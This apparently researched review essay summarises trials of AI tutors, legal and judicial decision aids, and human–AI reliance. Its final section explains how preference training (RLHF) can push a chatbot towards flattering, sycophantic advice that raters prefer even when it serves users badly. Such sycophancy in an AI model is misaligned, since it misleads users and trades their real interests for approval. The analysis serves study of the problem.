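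The video group did no studying during its hour, so any hour of GRE practice might have produced some of the 6-point gain. The comparison with human tutors is more informative, because both groups got an hour of individual teaching. It suggests that current LLMs with simple instructions can teach test questions roughly as well as a person, at least for an hour. The researchers found equivalence for the maths section but could not establish it for the verbal section. They also excluded incomplete and low-effort sessions, so the comparison does not include everyone who was assigned to a group.

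### Exams after a term or a year

Most of these tests took place within hours or weeks of the AI help. Three trials published in 2026 lasted at least a term, and their results range from a useful gain to a substantial loss.

*One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy, a website with maths lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach pupils without giving answers. The pupils used both during the schools' existing daily remedial maths sessions, so the programme did not add lessons.

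In one school year, the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. The estimate for pupils who used it actively all year was 0.14, but this depends on assumptions about those who used it less. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the chatbot may have added little to the exercises. They are far smaller than many gains in one-day experiments, but small gains are normal in education. A review cited in the 19-university trial below found a median gain of 0.10 standard deviations across randomized trials in schools.

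*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging long trial. It involved 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mostly in courses such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools either immediately or at least a term later. Many instructors built coaches that ask guiding questions or tutors that set practice problems, and others created simulated clients for students to interview.

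Students in classes with the AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on supervised exams taken without AI (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues estimated this by comparing how much each class's results had changed from earlier terms with the same instructor. The comparison with earlier terms matters because the learning analysis covered only 44 class-terms (one class taught for one term), few enough that chance could easily have put better-performing classes in one group.

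The researchers excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the exams. This exclusion was unplanned but sensible, since those exams would have measured performance rather than learning. The main analysis also dropped two classes that had barely introduced their tools, but including them gave similar results.

As in the Nigerian programme, control classes ran as usual with no comparable addition, while the other classes often gained practice problems and exam preparation. Instructors who had just redesigned part of a course may also have taught it with more enthusiasm. Some of the gain could have come from this extra material and effort. Attendance, homework and similar measures showed no clear increase, but they would not include much of the studying students did at home.

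Students' opinions again matched their exam results poorly. In a survey, students who said the AI tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1. But scores on the universities' own course evaluations did not rise, and the estimated effect was slightly negative.

A trial at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 2,379 undergraduates an AI tutor built into their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

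Liu and colleagues suggest that students used the tutor in place of existing learning activities. That would explain both results, but a student who asks the tutor a question instead of opening a course page is not necessarily studying less. Final grades can also include more than supervised exams. The harm is also unlikely to apply to every tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that another study by the same researcher found tentative signs of gains when struggling middle-school pupils did a little AI-supported maths practice.

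### Which features help students learn?

Li and colleagues think their trial succeeded where others failed because instructors designed the tools for their own students. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign any classes to a centrally designed tutor. Their explanation relies on comparing trials that also differed in their courses, models and exams.

Researchers have directly randomized only a few features, including human support for the student. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found in two trials that elementary-school pupils engaged more with an AI literacy platform when an in-person tutor helped them. But engagement is a process measure, and the Turkish practice sessions show that such measures can improve without students learning more.

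| Feature | Result | Did researchers randomize the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain chat that gives full answers | Higher practice marks but lower exam marks than textbooks (Bastani and colleagues) | Yes |
| Hints with teachers' solutions and advice | Higher practice and exam marks than a plain chat, but exam marks no higher than with textbooks (Bastani and colleagues) | Yes, but only as a package |
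| Reading alone before using the AI | Lower exam scores than with constant access (Fischer and colleagues) | Yes |
| AI advice to a human tutor | More pupils mastered the lesson (*Tutor CoPilot*) | Yes |
| Asking for explanations as well as code, or in place of it | Higher quiz scores (Shen and Tamkin) | No, users chose |
| Faster replies | More practice and larger gains in maths (Northcutt and colleagues) | No, this is a correlation |

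When students are practising a skill they will later need on their own, the best-supported choice is a tutor that gives hints rather than answers. But only one trial here compared such a tutor with a plain chat, and it found that the tutor prevented harm but didn't improve learning over textbooks. Students using the Harvard and Tennessee tutors, which also held back answers, did gain. Those trials didn't test a version that gave answers freely, so they can't show how much of the gain came from holding back.

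The evidence is weaker for the common advice that students should always struggle alone first. Fischer's experiment contradicts it for reading a text, at least over 25 minutes, and LearnLM's supervisors often had to cut its questioning short because pupils were losing patience. A good tutor probably has to judge whether another attempt or an explanation would teach the student more. The tutor can't rely on practice marks to decide, because the AI tutor in Turkey that more than doubled pupils' practice marks didn't raise their exam marks.

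## Does AI help lead to better legal decisions and results?

Legal results should be easier to track than learning because courts record who won, who lost their home and who failed to appear. Researchers have used those records to study advice to judges, but there is very little evidence about people who ask a chatbot about their own legal problems.

### People with a legal problem

No finished randomized trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI help changes what people file, whether they lose by default, whether they keep their homes or how their cases end.

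*The New Pro Se* (2026) describes a surge in federal civil lawsuits filed by people without a lawyer as generative AI spread. Chatbots may have contributed by making complaints easier to write, but the timing alone does not show that they did. More filings are also not necessarily a good result, since good advice can mean talking someone out of a hopeless lawsuit.

Trials of human legal help show how hard it is to detect an effect on results. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied 207 people appealing decisions about unemployment benefits. A randomly chosen group was offered representation by the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students. The clinic was well respected, yet Greiner and Pattanayak called the results unexpected and cautioned against generalizing from them too much or too little.

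Any result from a trial of this size warrants caution. If about half of the claimants would win without help, the margin of error on the difference in win rates between two equal groups is about 14 percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, and about 3,000 to detect a 5-point one. A chatbot can't question a witness or negotiate with the other side, so its effect is probably smaller than a lawyer's and would take a larger trial to detect.

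Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared two levels of help for people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Some got an offer of a full attorney-client relationship, and others got a referral to a programme that provides a lawyer for the day. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in who kept the home, what happened to unpaid rent or how much work the case made for the court. As with therapy chatbots and workbooks, the control group also received useful help.

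Legal help can also backfire. In a 2025 Arizona study, tenants facing eviction got a link to a website that let them look up their case, explore possible defences and automatically fill in an answer or counterclaim. This left tenants worse off, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). One possible reason is that a tenant who fights a weak case may lose the chance of a reasonable settlement. The coalition doesn't describe the website as AI, but a chatbot could easily do the same things, so a study of one should not count a completed form as a success.

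Better outcome measures are available. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in the registry entry *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, plan to record whether tenants in Los Angeles file an answer, lose by default, find a lawyer or have their case dismissed, and whether the court orders them out. The trial is due to end in December 2027. Stanford University (2026) describes another trial, already under way, of redesigned eviction notices combined with text reminders and free online access to court documents. The same team is piloting two AI tools. One helps court staff find legal errors before a court enters a default judgment, and the other directs people to suitable legal help. Unlike a chatbot, the error-finding tool could protect tenants who never ask for advice.

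### Lawyers and legal-aid staff

Research on lawyers has mostly measured their written work. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worked on an early trial in which law students used GPT-4. Models of that generation made legal work faster but sometimes invented cases and facts. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools that might reduce this problem. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them.

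*Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, a dataset index entry from Empirical Economics of AI, describes a one-time experiment in 2025 with 127 law students. They completed six kinds of legal task, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. AI raised productivity on five of the six, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. A gain of 100% means doing twice as much work per hour. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts and sources.

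In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz argues for comparing lawyers who use AI with similar lawyers who don't. The trial made that kind of comparison, but it measured only the work product. A grader can tell whether a letter is clear and well argued, but not whether it would have persuaded a landlord to settle. The client's result also depends on the facts, the judge and the other side, which may have AI as well. The better memos, like the better clinical notes in Kenya, therefore show an improvement in the process but not necessarily in results. The time savings could matter more for clients than the better writing, but only if lawyers take on more cases or cut their fees as a result.

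AI may also make good work worse. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* summarises research by Schwarcz in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. The association suggests these writers were tired or rushed, or deferred too much to the AI. In the Kenyan business trial, by contrast, the weaker owners did worse with AI advice.

Time savings are especially valuable in legal aid, where offices turn many people away. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), Chien and Kim gave 91 people paid AI tools for one to two months. Afterwards, 90% reported higher productivity, though Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that only a quarter described the increase as medium to high.

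These figures have no control group, because everyone got the tools. Chien and Kim randomly assigned only extra support, which included examples from colleagues, office hours and personal assistance. Comparing staff with and without it can show whether support helps them use AI, but not whether AI helps them do better work. The study did not measure whether the offices served more clients or won more cases.

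A trial with caseworkers who help people get public benefits tested accuracy more directly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot made caseworkers in Los Angeles 40% more accurate on average, with the largest gains in the hardest client scenarios. In a 14-week pilot, however, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. The accuracy of benefits advice is closer to a real outcome than the quality of a memo, because a wrong answer can directly cost a family money. But the trial did not track what families received.

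### A risk score for judges

The most thorough trial with judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which is a simple statistical tool, not an LLM. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The tool uses a fixed formula to score the person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, based on their age, current charge and criminal history. It also flags a higher risk of violent crime, and it doesn't use race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

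From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers provided the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. After two years of follow-up, they analysed the results and reported them in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

To tell whether the score improved decisions, researchers need to count two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then commits a crime, which usually shows up in the records. The other is demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Researchers can't observe this second kind, because they never see what that person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If researchers counted only the mistakes they could see, a judge who locked everyone up would appear to make none.

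### Comparing mistakes that nobody can see

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare the mistakes of judges with and without the score, even though researchers can't observe which people faced unnecessary bail. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but researchers can count how many of those people got a signature bond, and the rest faced unnecessary bail. If judges with the score correctly release 10 more of them, they must also have demanded unnecessary bail from about 10 fewer.

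The invented counts below show this for two groups of 1,000 hearings.

| Decision and what the person would do on a signature bond | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 570 | 580 | +10 |
| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 180 | 150 | −30 |
| Cash bail, no new crime (mistake) | Unknown | Unknown | −10 |
| Cash bail, new crime (correct) | Unknown | Unknown | +30 |

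Unnecessary bail falls from 30 cases to 20 if 600 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble, and from 230 to 220 if 800 would have. The drop is 10 either way, so the score prevents 40 mistakes per 1,000 hearings in this example, although nobody can say how many mistakes the judges made in total.

People may also disagree about which mistake is worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate harm as the share of releases followed by a crime plus *w* times the share of unnecessary bail decisions, where *w* is how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime. The improvement in the example is 30 + 10 = 40 points if the two mistakes are equally bad (*w* = 1), and 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 points if unnecessary bail is twice as bad (*w* = 2).

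The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not be quite true in Dane County, because the recommendation also covered supervision. If judges ordered closer supervision when they had the score, some released people might have behaved better for that reason, and the two groups would no longer be directly comparable. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not change the judge's decision in the next. To make this more plausible, the researchers analysed only first arrests.

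### Judge alone, judge with score and score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not the final result. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had not seen it and 75% when they had. But seeing it did not significantly change how often they were wrong overall about who would commit a new crime, and the estimate was fairly precise. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also found no significant reduction in mistakes about violent crime or missed court dates.

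The researchers then estimated what the results would have been if every decision had followed the score's recommendation. When the score recommended bail but the judge released the person, the records show what happened next. The outcome is missing only where the score recommended release and the judge demanded bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases where judges did not see the score. The researchers assumed the best and then the worst about those people to get a range of possible results.

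Across that range, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions did, without clearly identifying more people who would go on to commit a crime. Among non-white arrestees, the score's overall error rate for new crime was significantly higher than the judges', even though race was not an input. The researchers tried values of *w* from 0.01 to 100 and never found clear evidence in favour of the score. Judges were clearly better once unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime.

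The researchers also gave Llama 3 the information used by the formula and asked it to choose between release and bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judges'. But judges see and hear things in a hearing that were not included in Llama 3's input, and no judge saw its answers. The result is a reason not to let that model decide alone, but we can learn little from it about how well a current LLM could advise a judge.

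### Why the score didn't change results

The final results are consistent with the interim ones. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the score and 58% when they did not, so the score clearly influenced some decisions. But Griffin and colleagues found new crimes in 28% of all cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

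Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been a poor way to distinguish people's risk, since people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, while the other 95% would behave the same either way.

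If that estimate is right, even a perfect adviser could have prevented misconduct by only about one person in 20. The estimate also reveals a weakness that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in how they count mistakes. They treat bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even someone who would commit the same crime after paying bail. An adviser might do more good by identifying people judges could release without bail at no extra risk.

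Results have been similar elsewhere. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

### An LLM for judges in Pakistan

A much larger trial has tested an LLM with judges, but it mainly measured how many cases they resolved. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group was given and trained to use JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani laws and rulings. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group got only the general course.

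Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. District courts with more judges who had the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or about 1,850 cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, so there is no sign that judges were rushing their decisions.

The estimate for resolved cases is less certain than the size of the trial suggests, because the court records cover whole districts rather than individual judges. About 77% of the judges were in the group with specific training, so a district's exposure probably depended heavily on how many of its judges had signed up, and sign-up was not random. Mehmood and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing how results changed over time, and found that more and less exposed districts had been similar beforehand.

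Resolving more cases could greatly help a country with 2.26 million pending, but it does not show that judges decided them better. People may not appeal a bad ruling because they can't afford to. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that judges wrote before and after the trial began, and quality improved slightly, if at all. GPT agreed with experienced Pakistani lawyers about the better opinion 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But it may favour writing that another GPT model helped to produce, and a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result. In a stronger test, experienced judges would review the full case files and decide whether each ruling was right, without knowing which rulings involved AI.

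## When does a person with AI advice beat the person or the AI alone?

Judges in Wisconsin made about as many mistakes with the risk score as without it, and doctors in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial scored well below GPT-4 alone. These results are disappointing because a person and an AI that make different mistakes should be able to correct each other. Whether they do depends on what the person does when the two disagree.

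### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a person choosing between two options is right 60% of the time without help, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. Both are right in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8), only the AI is right in 32%, only the person is right in 12%, and both are wrong in 8%. They disagree when only one of them is right, which is 44% of cases.

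| What the person does when they disagree with the AI | Share of all decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Never follows it | 48 + 12 = 60% |
| Follows it half the time | 48 + 16 + 6 = 70% |
| Follows it 80% of the time | 48 + 25.6 + 2.4 = 76% |
| Always follows it | 48 + 32 = 80% |
| Follows it 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong | 48 + 25.6 + 9.6 = 83% |
| Follows it only when it is right | 48 + 32 + 12 = 92% |

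Someone who can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice does better by following it more often, but can never score above the AI's 80%. To beat the AI, a person has to be right more than half the time when they overrule it. The person who scores 83% is right in 60% of the cases where they overrule the AI, while the person who scores 76% is right in only 27% and would do better by always following it.

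The example is optimistic, because people and AI often find the same questions hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and GPT-5-mini wrong on about 16% of questions. This happened on only 8.9%, so even someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored about 78%.

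### What hundreds of experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

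| Experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (−0.09 to +0.48) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 (+0.28 to +0.66) |

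One experiment in the analysis may help explain the last two rows. It used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People told fake hotel reviews from real ones 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simple calculation supports this. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who followed the AI in a random 78% of disagreements would score 69% on the reviews. Following the AI at random, however often, could not produce a score of 90% on the birds.

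The comparison is harsh in that it measures the person with AI advice against whichever of the two did better alone, which someone deciding whether to trust an AI may not know beforehand. The AI systems were also mostly older. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Results with LLMs are not clearly different from the earlier ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than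 whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall was 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The average also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, two largely separate sets of studies both found that AI usually helps people, but that a person with AI usually does no better than whichever of the two is better alone.

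### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition that told participants the right answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. That estimate is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments randomized who got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the improvement.

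*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback in four experiments. People discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, usually an LLM, that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some LLMs always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable LLM 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable LLM persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which was not a significant difference.

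Feedback taught people which adviser to trust, but there was little sign that they could tell a good argument from a bad one. LLMs were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it only if the person was already very confident in their own answer. This matters because a real chatbot is right about some things and wrong about others. Someone who knows only its overall record can decide how often to follow it, but can at best match its accuracy. Many users don't even learn that record, because a problem such as a headache usually passes whether or not the advice was good.

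### Explanations often just make people follow more

Seeing an AI's explanation for its prediction did not make people more accurate in a study by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The study asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction that GPT-4o had made in March 2025, and most also saw its explanation, in a neutral or more persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the AI more, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

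These participants found out the right answer after every case, so they had the combination that Berger and colleagues recommend. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from. In each group, between 22% and 31% of participants were more accurate than the AI, but with so few cases, some would be by luck.

An explanation can also raise accuracy without making people better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). As in the arithmetic above, following a mostly correct AI more often improves people's accuracy, but only up to the AI's own accuracy.

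The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were right.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
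|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the LLM's explanations were better at both accepting the AI's right answers and correcting its wrong ones, and they were more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. But each group had only 20 people, and they would have had fewer mistakes to correct with a more accurate AI.

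The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which 27 people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

The difference may come from how easily people can check an explanation. A reader can compare an argument about a short text with the text itself, but a written account of a visual pattern may be as hard to follow as the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. Someone with a medical question usually can't check an explanation easily.

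### Confidence scores and thinking first

Evidence is mixed on whether showing how sure the AI is helps people decide which answers to doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which it helped people identify unreliable advice. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect on performance, and in the LSAT experiment people who saw probabilities were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer. Confidence scores are also useful only if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating the two on questions about deception.

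Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, this and similar interruptions reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. However, three such measures failed when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such measures may have increased overreliance.

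Reducing overreliance does not always improve decisions. Suppose committing to an answer first makes the person in the worked example follow the AI in 60% of disagreements instead of 80%. They will accept less wrong advice but also reject more good advice, and their accuracy will fall from 76% to 72%. Researchers who test these methods need to report final accuracy as well as how often people accepted bad advice.

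### Do novices or experts gain more?

In several early workplace studies, AI helped weaker workers most, but the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when its output is reliably good, or when it passes on expertise that weaker users lack, as with a customer-service assistant trained on successful agents' conversations. It widens the gap when users have to decide for themselves what to accept.

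Studies can also disagree because some measure whether AI help improves people's own performance, while others measure whether people with AI help do better than both the person and the AI alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were worse than the AI, its help improved their performance by 0.74 standard deviations, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, they gained less, but with its help they did better than either alone. A novice can therefore gain more from AI help, while an expert is more likely to improve on the AI's performance. The finding about experts is less certain after the 2026 update, in which people who were better than the AI no longer gained by a wide margin.

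How accurately people judge their own ability also affects how much they gain from AI advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. The AI was better than the average participant but worse than the best. Less able people gained more from it. But among equally able people, those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more, by about 20% for each standard deviation in that accuracy. Someone who is bad at guessing ages benefits from knowing it, because they will defer to the AI rather than overconfidently overrule it.

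*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, whose average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Less accurate radiologists did not clearly gain more, but the link between lower accuracy and larger gains became about twice as strong when Martin compared radiologists who were equally realistic about their own accuracy. This implies that less accurate radiologists were also less realistic, which hid part of their potential gain. That could explain why studies that look only at skill disagree, although the result was not significant in a smaller sample of 140 radiologists. Neither study involved a chatbot or randomly assigned how well people knew their own ability.

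With LLMs, skill at using the tool may matter more than knowledge of the subject. In a randomized experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject with an LLM or with traditional resources. Skill at getting, filtering and checking the LLM's answers predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or even lost. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites similar work by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that people's ability when working alone and their ability when working with AI are distinct traits.

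If so, training might help, but the evidence is limited. Anand and Idan found that giving people concept maps made their results more equal, though not necessarily better on average. In Pakistan, specific training led judges to use JudgeGPT more, but the trial did not test whether they got better at spotting its mistakes.

### Why not always follow the AI?

As models improve, overruling them becomes harder to justify. If the AI in the worked example is right 95% of the time, only the person is right in 3% of cases, and only the AI is right in 38%. Someone who follows the AI 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong scores about 90%. That is 5 points below the AI alone, although the same person beat the weaker AI by 3 points. To beat the stronger AI while still rejecting 80% of its wrong advice, the person would have to accept more than about 94% of its correct advice when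 they disagree.

Xu and colleagues used people's answers only when the AI seemed unsure, and the AI's answers otherwise. The best version of this method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference far too small for the experiment to detect. Even on the questions where the AI was least certain, showing people its two most likely answers helped them significantly only when the AI was right.

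Combining separate judgments works better when the people know the subject and make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. But this method combines answers by a formula, so it doesn't help one patient decide whether to believe a chatbot.

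Someone with no special knowledge will often do best by accepting a good model's advice on a question with a right answer. This assumes that the model is as accurate on their problem as it was in tests, which fails if they leave out information it needs, as people did in the Oxford trial. It also assumes that they know how good the model is at that kind of question. Clinicians in Kenya often adopted harmful advice at least in part, and if they had always followed the AI, they would have adopted all of it.

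A person may help most by supplying facts that the model doesn't have. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to someone who once had a bleeding stomach ulcer and hasn't mentioned it. That person has a good reason to reject the advice, however accurate the model usually is. Mentioning the ulcer and asking again would be even better, because the model may then suggest something safer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly proposes that research teams work out what information the people and the AI each have that the other lacks, and when to accept an AI recommendation automatically.

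People also decide what the goal is. A model might correctly predict that surgery offers a patient the longest life, but the patient may care more about spending the next few months at home. A more accurate prediction wouldn't settle that choice. A competent adult can also refuse a treatment even when the model is right that it would work.

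## What do outcome trials imply for training models to be helpful?

How much people should rely on a chatbot's advice depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training. One of the main rewards is based on which answers people prefer, and people usually choose before they know how the advice worked out. If they sometimes prefer advice that serves them badly, training can make a model's advice worse for them while its ratings improve.

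### How ratings become a training signal

Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. Next, they train it on preferences, a stage often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the mathematics of this stage.

Suppose a user skipped a friend's birthday dinner to go to a concert, and now the friend is upset. Answer A tells the user they did nothing wrong. Answer B says the friend has reason to be hurt and suggests apologising.

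First, raters read both answers and choose the one they prefer. Next, the developer trains a **reward model**, which gives every answer a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, raters would prefer each one half the time. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score has to be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

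Finally, the developer trains the chatbot's model to earn high scores. Left unchecked, this could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model's original answers. The model that strikes the best balance follows a simple rule:

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 4.05 and the odds grow about 58-fold. A model that began at even odds would then give answer A about 98% of the time. The calculation doesn't include what happens to the friendship, so the result is the same whether answer A ends it or saves it.

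| Share of raters who prefer A | How often the model gives A, penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

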